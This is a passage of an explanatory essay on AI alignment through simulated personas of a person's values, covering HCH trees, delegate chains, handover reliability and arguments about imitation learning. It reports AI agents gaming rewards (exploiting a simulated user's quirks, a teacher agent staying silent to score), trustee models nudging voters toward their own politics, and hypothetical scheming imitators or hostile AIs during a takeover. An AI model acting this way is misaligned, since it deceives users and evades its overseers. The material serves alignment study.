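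There is some experimental evidence that optimising against a simulated person can go wrong. *LOGIGEN* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train AI agents to help a user simulated by a language model. In one low-temperature setting, where the output had little randomness, the agent's scores with that simulated user stayed high throughout training, but its scores with a different model playing the user rose and then fell. The agent had apparently learned to exploit quirks of the first simulator. The second user was also a simulation, so this doesn't show how real people would have fared. Making the simulated user more varied reduced the problem.

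### Untested cases and irreversible choices

A search can also lead to situations unlike any in which the persona was tested. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term *extremal Goodhart* for cases where a measure tracks what we care about across ordinary options but fails at the extremes, often with little warning. For example, a persona could learn from Ana's record that she is happier with fewer obligations, and this may predict well how she would choose between a 35-hour and a 50-hour week. An AI system that can rearrange her whole life might then offer her one in which nobody needs anything from her, a mistake that tests on working hours would not have revealed.

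If Ana has moved abroad, changed careers and let her friendships lapse because of the statement, withdrawing it won't bring the friendships back. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who can regularly replace the AI's goal, depending on what has become scarce, can gain from the AI even if it otherwise behaves as badly as the goal allows. When friendship fell to 5, Ana would add it to the statement. But she would have to notice the decline in time, and the AI would have to accept the new goal.

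Mistakes in an open-ended answer can also be harder to correct later. If Ana uses the statement to instruct her next delegate, that delegate will start with the same omission. An AI system that acted on one person's values on behalf of everyone would be even harder to correct, because its mistakes would affect people who never had a chance to object.

### When models weighed voters' interests

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a question about someone's vote becomes a little more open-ended. Political theorists use "delegate" in a narrower sense, for a representative who votes as the people they represent would. They have long distinguished delegates from trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in those people's interests.

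The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and write a biography of each. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on each person's behalf. Some proposals covered contested subjects such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. Others covered five subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, vaccination, genetically modified food, water fluoridation and free trade. Each proposal also had a version with the opposite meaning, in case a model tended to say yes to everything.

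As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it rated how good a yes and a no would each be for the person, from 0 to 100. Some prompts asked for one short-term and one long-term rating, and others asked for a rating for each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the ratings with various weights and cast the vote for whichever option scored higher. They also asked each model for its *default* vote, with no voter in the prompt.

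Margaret, one of the invented voters, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. The proposal was a government pension for everyone over 65. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote no because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it voted yes because it rated a yes at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and a no at 50 and 40.

On contested subjects, the trustees' votes moved towards the models' own defaults when the researchers gave most of the weight to the long term:

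| Votes that match the model's default | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92% on average. The shift varied widely between groups. The share of votes that matched the default rose from 19% to 62% for Republican voters and from 54% to 76% for people who earned under $50,000. It barely changed for Independents and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. Besides favouring the models' politics, the trustees made the voters more alike, and the gap between the two parties shrank from 73 points to 24.

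On the subjects where experts agree, the same change looks more like an improvement. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%, though GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts slightly less often as a trustee. But the models' defaults on these subjects already matched the expert view, so we can't tell whether the trustees reasoned their way to better answers or just moved towards their defaults. For a question about someone's whole life, there is no expert consensus to help us tell these apart.

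The study is limited because its voters are invented. No real Margaret can tell us how she would vote, or what she would think after reading the trustee's reasons. Some of the change in votes from delegate to trustee might match how real voters would change their minds after thinking about the next thirty years. The trustee also answered a different question, since it rated Margaret's own well-being. She may oppose the pension because she thinks it unfair to taxpayers, even if it would benefit her, and that rating leaves her conviction out. Still, when the models had more to decide, their own views influenced the votes more. A delegate that writes a statement of everything Ana values would have much more to decide than these trustees did.

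### How much models know about what people value

A delegate that knew a lot about human values would at least have a good starting point. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested this knowledge with pairs of short life stories. A typical story described someone's work, family, friendships, hobbies, income, age at death and cause of death. The researchers varied the income by up to a third in either direction, and the age at death from 60 to 90. They asked roughly 2,900 Americans which life in each pair they would prefer for themselves, then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about the same pairs. Nobody had yet published the human results, so the model couldn't have learned them in training.

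| Who made the two choices | Correlation | Share that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering at once | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, about four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

The model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because people's answers are noisy. After adjusting for noise, the researchers estimate that the model identified the life most people prefer in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first. Both estimates are imprecise. The model's choices also implied values similar to people's for whole stories, including their mixtures of love, work and community.

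The model did less well at estimating how much of one thing people would trade for another, which a statement of someone's values would need to include. When it answered at once, its choices implied a value for a longer life, relative to income, that was 44% higher than people's choices did, a difference that could be chance. When it reasoned first, the figure was 126%, which is too large to dismiss as chance. If people would give up $1,000 of yearly income for a slightly longer life, the model's choices would imply giving up about $1,440 without reasoning and $2,260 with it. Reasoning made the model better at picking the more popular life but apparently worse at judging how much income people would give up for extra years.

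Details about individuals also did little to help the model. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions on topics such as risk, money and long life. With both, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered at once, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned. The model seems to have picked up a good deal about what Americans typically want, which would help a delegate avoid a monstrous statement. But Ana would still have to tell the delegate how she differs from the typical American, or it would have to find out.

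Even a perfect match wouldn't have shown what people value. People may care more about long life than their choices suggest, because a story about a lively musician may distract them from the age at which she dies. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model recovers people's preferences or copies their biases. They suggest testing it on decisions where researchers already know the bias.

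### Asking people instead of listing their values

Defenders of indirect plans, such as the one from 2012 that would let a simulated person reflect for centuries, have a reply to much of this. They would tell the AI to do what people want and to ask them when a decision comes up, rather than use a persona to write a list of values. If friendship were missing from such a list, an AI following it would have no reason to add it, but an AI trying to find out what Ana wants could learn about friendship from her complaints.

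On this view, errors in a model of a person are also less dangerous than they seem. A badly flawed model will make bad predictions, which ordinary observations of the person should quickly show to be wrong. The model only has to be good enough for the AI to understand whom to ask, and the person can supply the details.

Under this reply, the AI doesn't need the right list, but it still needs a roughly correct idea of what counts as wanting something, as opposed to saying so under pressure or choosing it by mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies to that idea too. The AI must also be able to ask without steering the answer, which is hard even for an interviewer with no plans of their own, as Low and Duys warn.

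People must also be able to answer the questions they are asked. Ana can say whether she would rather see her friends tonight, but not what she would think after a century of reflection. The AI could ask a simulation of her instead. But observations of Ana's ordinary life would only reveal errors such as getting her friends' names wrong, not whether the simulation would begin to diverge from her in its fortieth year of thought.

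### Can a roughly right start correct itself?

A more ambitious reply is that the first statement only has to be approximately right. Suppose an AI system initially aims to act on human values, knows that it understands them incompletely, and so tries to learn more. Each improvement should make it better at finding the next one. Defenders of this reply call this a region of convergence, meaning that any system that starts close enough will move towards full agreement with human values. Language models might be a good starting point because they have learned so much about what people want, and the life-story results give this some support.

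In the usual version of the argument, the AI learns by Bayes' rule, which updates the odds between two explanations according to how well each predicted the evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one explanation / its probability under the other)

Suppose the AI starts out 70% confident that Ana values work more than her friends, and 30% confident that she values her friends more but can't ignore her email. Both explanations make it equally likely that she will work late, so the likelihood ratio is 1 each evening she does. After a thousand such evenings, the AI will still be 70% confident that she values work more.

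The AI can make progress if it assumes that what Ana says on holiday, when she is rested, is a better guide. Suppose she is four times as likely to say she misses her friends if she values them more than if she doesn't. After three such remarks, the AI will be about 96% confident that she does, provided each counts as separate evidence. But if Ana makes these remarks only because her friends are in the room, the AI will be just as confident and wrong. Its conclusion depends on an assumption it didn't get from the evidence.

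The AI must also consider the right explanation. *Embedded Agency* notes that Bayesian estimates remedy the optimizer's curse only if we make this kind of assumption. If Ana works late because she is afraid to go home, an AI that considers only work and email as explanations will become more and more certain of one or the other.

The early mistakes have to be reversible as well. The AI might understand Ana's values very well after ten years, but she can't get those ten years back. It has to act cautiously while it is uncertain, and identify which of its uncertainties matter. It also has to count Ana's objections as evidence about her values. If it is already sure that she values work above everything else, it may dismiss her complaint about lost friendships as a passing weakness and arrange her week so that she has less time to dwell on it.

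## Can a long question about values be cut into short ones?

Ana can't report what she would conclude after a century of thought, so several proposals would build that answer out of many short ones, each from a persona that closely resembles her. A persona that thinks for only a day has little time to drift out of character. The real Ana could also spend a day on the same question, so somebody could compare her answer with the persona's. The drawback is that each short-lived persona has to pass its work to the next.

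### A tree of consultations

Paul Christiano calls one such design HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person, Hugh, has a limited time, perhaps a day, to answer a question. He has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

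*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on dividing up problems, uses the example of 351 × 5,019. The person at the top could ask one copy for 300 × 5,019, another for 50 × 5,019 and a third for 1 × 5,019, then add the answers to get 1,761,669. If everyone passed the question on unchanged, nobody would ever answer it. The tree produces an answer only if each copy answers what it can and splits the rest into easier questions.

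A tree with ten levels, in which each person can ask ten questions, contains about 1.1 billion people, who together do three million years of thinking. One forum commenter guessed that people who start out knowing no calculus could work out general relativity in a tree this size, but added that most people were less optimistic.

Ana could use a tree of copies to ask how much weight friendship should have in her life. One copy might consider which late evenings at work she has regretted, and another which friendships would survive a move abroad. Each copy runs too briefly for much persona or deliberative drift. In 2016, Christiano thought HCH was the best available precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

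One problem is that the copy considering Ana's friendships isn't told what its answer is for, so it may leave out the detail that matters most. The parts of Ana's question also depend on each other, unlike the parts of a sum. One copy may conclude that she should take a job abroad, and another that she should live near her ageing father. Both answers could be reasonable, but the Ana at the top has only a day to notice the conflict and settle it.

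Ought points out that an error by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and that an error lower down can do the same if the people who rely on it aren't careful. Some failures may go unnoticed because each person sees only part of the problem and acts sensibly on that part.

One remedy is to keep every answer open to revision. When somebody corrects an answer, the system marks the conclusions that depend on it as out of date, and other people revise them. People could also inspect a record of the whole tree. But one person couldn't read much of that record in a short shift, so examining it would require another tree, which might fail in the same way.

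A large tree also gives bad ideas more chances to reach the top. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a copy far down the tree who ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is catchy enough, each level will pass it upward. Even if only one copy in a million did this, a tree of 1.1 billion copies would produce about 1,100 such messages, and the catchiest would be the most likely to reach the top.

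### A chain of delegates

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, mainly discuss how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't see it for themselves, such as whether someone has tampered with a security camera. In an appendix, they assume that this problem is solved and sketch how honest answers could guide a powerful AI. The sketch is an alternative to Christiano's 2012 plan, which relied on a simulated person reflecting for centuries. With Ana as the person, it would work roughly as follows:

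1. The AI predicts several possible futures, such as one in which it locks Ana's door tonight and one in which it doesn't.
2. Ana asks the AI about the version of herself in each future, 24 hours from now. Is she safe, and has she eaten? She then picks the version she would most trust to take over from her. She may also pick someone else, for example if she thinks another person would decide more wisely.
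3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would pick next, then whom the next one would pick, and continues for a long time.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Ana judges only one day, as she already does when she plans tomorrow. Nobody has to evaluate the distant future until the chain reaches people who understand it. The AI doesn't need to predict those people's opinions in detail. It mainly has to keep people safe and gather resources they can use once they have worked out what they want.

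This design avoids asking Ana a question she can't answer, but it adds a possible error at every handover. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could add up and send the chain off course. They reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, and they compare it to a bucket brigade, because the person Ana will be in ten years depends on thousands of daily choices, each made by a slightly different Ana.

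That is a fair reply to anyone who would otherwise just let Ana live her life, but it doesn't show that the chain ends somewhere good, and they say they don't know whether it does. In ordinary life Ana makes each new choice herself, but in the chain the AI has to predict every choice after the first, so each later link can add a fidelity error as well as a poor decision.

A check that covers 24 hours can also miss slow changes. Christiano and colleagues imagine a cleverly designed ten-second advert that leads a viewer to decide, five years later, to devote their time to making paperclips. The viewer would seem perfectly normal the day after seeing it.

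The proposed remedy, which doesn't require anyone to spot the manipulation, is for the AI to give little weight to the one version of Ana who likes the paperclip outcome. Before seeing the advert, Ana would have been equally willing to trust versions of herself who saw other adverts, and nearly all of those versions would dislike that outcome.

Sometimes, however, the unusual version is the sane one. Most slight changes to the air people breathe might slowly drive them mad without anyone noticing at the time, and then most versions of Ana would be mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour conditions close to those that people are adapted to. They say that making this precise would take much more work.

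### Unlikely futures and reluctant witnesses

On a forum, a commenter asked Christiano what the 2021 design improved on. He replied that an AI might have been unable to reason about the abstract definition in the 2012 plan, and that the plan relied on hypothetical people very unlike real ones. The commenter then raised two problems with the new version.

The chain might lead to delegates in futures that the AI considers very improbable. For example, suppose each day's choice picks one of two equally likely versions of the next day. After 30 days, the chosen delegate lives in a future that had about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. An AI that wants power has to predict likely futures well, but it doesn't need to know what people would say in unlikely ones.

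Christiano answered that he wanted delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, partly because very alien people would be hard to predict. The AI would reason about them in general terms, without predicting any particular statement. The 2021 sketch also notes that if the world involves chance, people would have to choose between probability distributions over delegates, so the chain would not depend on a single lucky future.

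The commenter also asked how the last delegate, who is busy with their own life, could give an opinion on what today's person should do. Somebody could wake a copy of the delegate and explain the situation, but the copy would then know that it wasn't living in the real world, which the new design was meant to avoid.

Christiano replied that, ideally, each person would say only what they want from their own future, as if giving instructions to their AI. Suppose they ask for something the AI can't provide because it failed to gather enough resources years earlier. The AI would then count that future as bad and consider others. The people in it would never have to judge their own world as a whole.

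He didn't think the strongest form of this could work. People may grow wiser and realise that something in their past went wrong, but if they report it, the AI may choose a different past in which they never exist. Suppose that in ten years Ana thinks her move abroad was a mistake, but she has a daughter who was born there. If the AI asks whether it should have kept her at home, she may say no whatever she thinks of the move.

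Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this. He thought any approach would have the problem if people regret their own early reflection. The problem is more specific to this design if they dislike something the AI did early on but hide it to protect their own existence. He thought many other ways of defining people's values seemed to have even worse problems of this kind.

### Starting each day afresh

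A comment on a post by Wentworth offers a simpler arrangement. Wentworth had considered asking a language model to predict what alignment researchers would write decades from now. The later the date, the further the model has to extrapolate from what they have written so far. The model might also predict that an AI would have taken over by then and be writing in the researchers' names.

The commenter suggested simulating the same day repeatedly. Each time, the simulated researcher wakes up with no memory of the earlier repetitions, reads the notes from them, adds to the notes and stops. After 365 repetitions, the notes contain a year's work, but it is still the same day in the simulation. Occasionally, the AI asks the real researcher a question to check that its predictions are still accurate.

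This limits persona drift because every day starts from the person as they are now, which is the version we have the most evidence about. It also filters deliberative drift. If Ana used the scheme, a change of mind would last only if a fresh simulation of her found the previous day's notes convincing. That should preserve changes based on good arguments and probably remove those caused by a passing bad mood.

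The filter also removes some changes she might want to keep. Ana may need months of living with the idea of leaving her job before she knows how she feels about it, and a page of notes can't replace that time. But she rereads any errors in the notes every morning, and she may be less inclined to question them because they are in her own words. The simulated Ana also finds 300 days of notes that she can't remember writing. The real Ana has never faced that situation, so her record gives less guidance on how she would react.

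Someone can measure the fidelity error for one day by giving the real Ana the same notes and a day to work on them, then comparing her results with her copy's. As with the moderator's sample of labels, a few checks can easily miss an occasional fault. The real Ana will also remember the notes from earlier checks, unlike her copies. Moving the restart date forward with the real calendar would help, and the commenter thought it more realistic.

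### The arithmetic of handovers

If a question needs 365 daily handovers, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of success is *p*³⁶⁵.

| Reliability of each handover | Chance that all 365 succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.6% |
| 99.9% | 69% |
| 99.99% | 96% |

A century of daily handovers would bring even the 99.99% chain down to a 2.6% chance of success.

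Nobody has measured how reliably people would choose whom to trust next, but experiments at Ought offer some evidence from an easier task, in which people judged short arguments one step at a time. They could expose some false claims by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments of five steps or fewer.

The calculation assumes that any failure is permanent and that each day's chance of success doesn't depend on earlier days. Neither assumption holds if someone who inherits a mistake can correct it, because a failure may then be temporary, and the state of tomorrow's notes depends on the state of today's. Suppose that each day, sound notes have a 1% chance of being spoiled and spoiled notes have a chance *r* of being corrected. As long as *r* isn't close to zero, the chance that the notes are sound after a year is about r / (r +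 0.01).

| Daily chance of repair | Chance that the notes are sound after 365 days |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

Dependence between days can also make things worse. A delegate who is slightly too devoted to work may choose a successor who is even more devoted. If every version of Ana would overlook the same fault, none of them will fix it, however many read the notes.

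*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how well repair can work on a suitable task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A system that makes a mistake on 1% of steps should fail after about 100 steps. The researchers had several language-model agents vote on each step and flagged suspicious responses. Their system completed more than a million steps without an error.

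Voting would also help a chain of 365 handovers if the errors were independent. With three voters who are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time, and the chance of getting through the year without an error rises from 2.6% to 90%. But several copies of one persona may all vote for the same mistake. The question of whom Ana should trust tomorrow may also have no correct answer, whereas an agent can work out the correct next move in the puzzle from the positions of the discs.

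### Can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

Even if every handover goes well, the result may be something nobody involved has judged as a whole. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) objects to Christiano's broader plan to build capable AI out of many weaker agents that each think only briefly. In some versions, the agents imitate people who work for a single day.

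Yudkowsky adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. If the room orders a meal, the person inside can't make it order what they like, because they don't know that the symbols are about food. Similarly, kind people who each handle a small part of a calculation can't make the result kind if they don't understand what the calculation is for.

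Yudkowsky's test case is a group of people who start the day knowing only arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were carrying out the steps of a cleverer program that none of them understood. They then couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or bad ends.

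Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said his argument had never relied on that. He thought a system becomes dangerous when something in it optimises for the wrong goal. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He granted that agents with good intentions could still carry out a harmful search together, which would leave the original problem unsolved. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and hoped to settle it with experiments.

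The length of a shift seems to matter a lot. In the comments, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. A sceptical commenter thought they probably could, because a week is long enough to learn what the others have found and add to it. The commenter was much less hopeful about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, who would become "human transistors" in a computation that none of them understood.

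Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies most directly to a large tree, where most copies see only a fragment of Ana's question. In the restart scheme, if the record is short enough to read in a day, each day's Ana can read all of it and reject the direction it has taken. In the chain, the last delegate judges the final action as a whole, but today's Ana may be unable to understand that judgement.

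### Experiments with short shifts

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment later in 2018 that divided mathematical puzzles among 103 programmers. Each puzzle required a short program. Each programmer received the notes and code of the previous players, worked for ten minutes and passed everything on. One person working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players spent 48 hours in total on 40 puzzles, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and solved four.

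The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could both understand the program and find the fault in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole shift to read what was there. This participant made the most progress when earlier players had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

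This is weak evidence against dividing up longer thought. The players were new to the method, some puzzles received only a few shifts, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. Goldhaber later said the failures might have come from the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software. Someone working for a day also has far more time to read notes and look for mistakes than someone working for ten minutes.

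AI agents have a similar problem when they take over each other's work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 software-repair tasks and had another agent continue. Some successors received only the half-finished code. Others also received a full log of the earlier work, a summary or a set of structured notes. These are the results when the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, did both halves of the work:

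| What the successor received | Median number of actions and results | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Code and full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Code and summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Code and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% |

The notes prevented a lot of repeated work but had a much smaller effect on whether the successor solved the task. With the summary or the structured notes, this model solved slightly more tasks, but the gains were small enough that they could be due to chance. Successors with only the code needed the most steps when the first agent had already failed a test and tried to fix the problem, because the files didn't show what that agent had tested or why it had changed the code.

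Ana's daily copies could have the same problem. A draft that gives friendship 40% of the weight doesn't show which arguments for 30% she has already considered and rejected, so the next Ana may spend her day repeating them. Fuller notes would prevent this but take longer to read. The programmers and coding agents could at least test their final answers, but on day 365 Ana will have only her own opinion to judge the statement by, after reading a year of arguments she doesn't remember making.

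## What risks come from using a language model and not a person or an upload?

Ana could leave a decision to her sister or, if the technology existed, to an upload of herself. Her sister has human limits and a human conscience, and the upload would have Ana's own. A language model simulating Ana has only its training and a record of her, so the main safety question is how it behaves in situations the record doesn't cover.

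### The case that imitation is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, gives the most direct defence. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept human extinction. A program that took control and accepted extinction would be such a terrible imitation of a person that anyone could tell the difference. Advanced imitators will probably imitate well, so they would very likely do neither. Greater skill at imitation should therefore make disaster less likely, whereas greater skill makes it more likely with agents trained to reach long-term goals as competently as possible.

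The argument is about extinction, not ordinary misconduct. People lie and steal, so a faithful imitation of a dishonest letting agent would cheat its clients. It would use the same methods as human letting agents, though, and clients and courts have some experience with those.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which suppose that some part of the imitator acquires a goal of its own. Yudkowsky objects that predicting a person well requires choosing what to think about, and that whatever makes those choices has the goal of predicting accurately. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers and no one interfering, so this part might try to take control. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest model of the choices' consequences covers only that calculation, and nothing in training supports a more complicated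 model in which they affect the rest of the world. That seems right for a model that learns only from records of what people did, but a delegate trained on the results of its own emails would have plenty of evidence that its choices affect the world.

A better-known objection is that a program with some other goal might imitate people perfectly during training, so that training doesn't change it, and then pursue its goal once people rely on it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a program would still need a part that works out what the person would do. During training, the scheming part would only approve that answer every time, which wouldn't improve the predictions. Since training keeps adjusting the parameters to improve predictions, it should gradually remove the scheming part or put it to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers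 build the network.

A third objection is that a model might learn "do this as well as possible" instead of "do this as Ana would", because the first rule may be simpler. But the rule has to fit all the data, including Ana's mistakes, and one that made her an ordinary person in most situations and a perfect planner in a few would be a clumsy explanation. The simulated pupils who solved the problem after any criticism aren't a clear counterexample, because developers had trained those models to give right answers, which pure imitation doesn't involve.

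Most personas run on assistants that developers first trained to predict text and then trained further with rewards, so the argument for pure imitators doesn't fully apply to them.

### Adding rewards to an imitator

Cohen's later work is more cautious about this combination. Developers who add rewards often include a penalty for moving away from the original predictor, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Switching to behaviour that the predictor gives a probability of *p* costs at most

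ln(1/p)

The trained agent can still do things the imitated person wouldn't do, even though the penalty is infinite if *p* is zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen because a careful imitator can't rule out much in a situation it has never seen.

Suppose an imitator has read a thousand polite letters from a tenant. The tenant may always be polite, or may be polite only until a landlord first writes in Welsh, and from then on do whatever gets the lowest rent. Both explanations predict the thousand letters equally well, so the imitator can favour the first only because it is simpler. If the second takes 10 more bits to describe, it gets 1/1,024 of the first's weight. When a Welsh letter arrives, an agent optimizing for low rents, and penalised for departing from the imitator's predictions, can switch to the ruthless behaviour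 for a penalty of about ln(1,024), or 7. It incurs this penalty roughly once, because after a few ruthless letters the imitator predicts more of them.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised learner. The limit on the penalty doesn't depend on how much data the learner has seen. The number of simple events that have never happened before falls as the learner sees more data, but extremely slowly.

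Another experiment tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on it played a teacher rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total penalty budget of 10 or 20 per conversation, and it learned to stay silent much of the time. Silence from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With the larger budget, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of these rewards. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the original model a better teacher than the agent 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger.

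A budget of 10 permits behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep staying silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". So the agent's behaviour was probably closer to the model's imitation of people than to how real people behave. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget did not make the agent more talkative. For delegates that run for a long time, a penalty that looks strict per word can still allow a permanent change of character.

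The silent teacher was rude rather than dangerous, and the proof assumes an ideal learner that nobody can build. But the experiment used the same general method that companies use to build commercial assistants.

One proposed remedy for imitation errors is an imitator that asks the person for help. It considers every explanation of the person's behavior that remains plausible, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three explanations put the chance that Ana would accept a clause in her lease at 70%, 60% and 10%. The lowest chance of accepting is 10% and the lowest chance of refusing is 30%. The imitator accepts or refuses with those probabilities, and asks her in the remaining 60% of cases. If the true explanation is among the three, the imitator is never more likely than Ana to take an action, so it never does anything she would never do. It also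 asks less often over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute these probabilities efficiently for a large model. The method also needs a person who can answer, so it works better for a lease than for predicting Ana's views after forty years of thought.

### Simulating a researcher or predicting a text

Cohen and Hutter also answer the objection that a model might treat its own recent words as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story by taking over the world. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of an author would only describe a takeover. This reply assumes that a human wrote the text, but Wentworth worries about text that no human wrote.

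Wentworth distinguishes two ways to have AI imitate safety researchers. The ideal version, which is close to uploading, puts the researchers in a stable, pleasant environment and lets them work for a long time. The version people usually have in mind trains a model to predict text, then asks it for a post that Wentworth will publish in 2050.

As the previous section mentioned, a model that forecasts well may expect an AI to be writing under Wentworth's name by then. That AI would presumably write posts to influence readers in ways that help bring about the AI takeover, and the model could produce such a post even if its only goal were accurate prediction. A model that stays close to what Wentworth has already written avoids this danger but adds little new. Nobody knows how wide the range is between forecasting too little to be useful and forecasting well enough to be dangerous.

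Simulated researchers don't have this problem, because their world contains no takeover, whatever happens in ours. A prompt can't create such a world, because it only gives the model evidence, such as a name and a date, from which the model infers what kind of world would produce a text with that heading. To get the researcher's work from a world other than the one the model infers, somebody would have to alter the model's internal workings. Wentworth thought early methods for doing this were promising but far from reliable enough.

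A milder form of the problem could affect Ana's delegate even without a takeover. If an AI assistant drafts half of her emails, a persona built from them partly imitates the assistant. The assistant's share may grow the further ahead she asks the delegate to look.

#### How many bits can imitation buy?

Wentworth also argues that imitating people can buy only a limited number of "bits" of improvement. One bit doubles the chance of success, so making an outcome with probability *p* nearly certain takes about

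log₂(1/p)

bits. Suppose a model concludes that humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI. Since 2⁵ is 32, humanity needs 5 bits. Asking the model for research from a future in which people succeeded picks out one future in 32, and in many of those the researchers may simply have done good work. If the chance is one in a million, humanity needs about 20 bits, and the surviving futures are mostly freak cases. Perhaps an asteroid or a nuclear war stopped AI development, in which case it probably stopped the research too.

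A solution the model returns is also more likely to be fake when real solutions are rarer. Suppose one future in a thousand contains a convincing but fake solution written by a hostile AI. If one future in 32 contains a real solution, about 97% of the solutions are real, but if only one in a million does, about 0.1% are.

A commenter replied that a condition can be very improbable without being dangerous. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, any particular 30-day sequence has a probability of about one in a billion, yet one such sequence occurs every month. Similarly, one could ask the model about a world where a series of plausible coincidences led to strict regulation of AI, though the commenter conceded that the model might attribute the coincidences to manipulation by a powerful AI. The danger therefore depends both on how unlikely a condition is and on whether it favours sinister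 explanations over innocent ones.

Despite these risks, Wentworth thinks imitating researchers is the best of the simple plans. Anyone who has to use it should start with dates in the near future and read the results before going further. Repeatedly restarting the same day, as in the previous section's scheme, mostly avoids long forecasts.

### The actress and the part

A language model that imitates a person may be quite unlike that person. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting someone can take more ability than being that person. For example, a writer can multiply two large prime numbers and list the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model must factor the product, which is much harder. Similarly, people make slips of the tongue without effort, but an observer would have to know someone extremely well to predict which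 slip they will make.

Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a character's errors without being equally prone to them. Later discussions use the term "alien actress", because a system trained on this harder task may not think like a human. A persona could therefore reproduce every mistake Ana makes while the system running it is more capable than she is and reasons differently. An upload has no actress behind it, because a copy of Ana's own mechanism produces its answers.

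Several commenters thought *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* claimed too much. Even if a task isn't capped at human ability, a particular model may not exceed that ability, and many tasks people do aren't capped there either. Christiano agreed that such models would probably think very differently from people, but he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict a person or *by* predicting one. If it works out Ana's lease by predicting her reasoning, her priorities probably guide the work. If it uses other reasoning to decide what the character of Ana should say, we know much less about what guides that reasoning. Christiano noted that the training objective alone doesn't determine which of these a model does.

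Wyeth accepts the argument in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* and explains it in terms of the computation required. Running a simulation of someone once produces one thing they might say. Training usually requires the probability of what they did say, and estimating that from simulations takes many runs. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within roughly 10% would take about 100,000 runs. Training might therefore favour a shortcut over a simulation. Wyeth thinks it is unclear whether such a shortcut would have long-term goals, but doesn't expect it to behave like the person in new situations by default.

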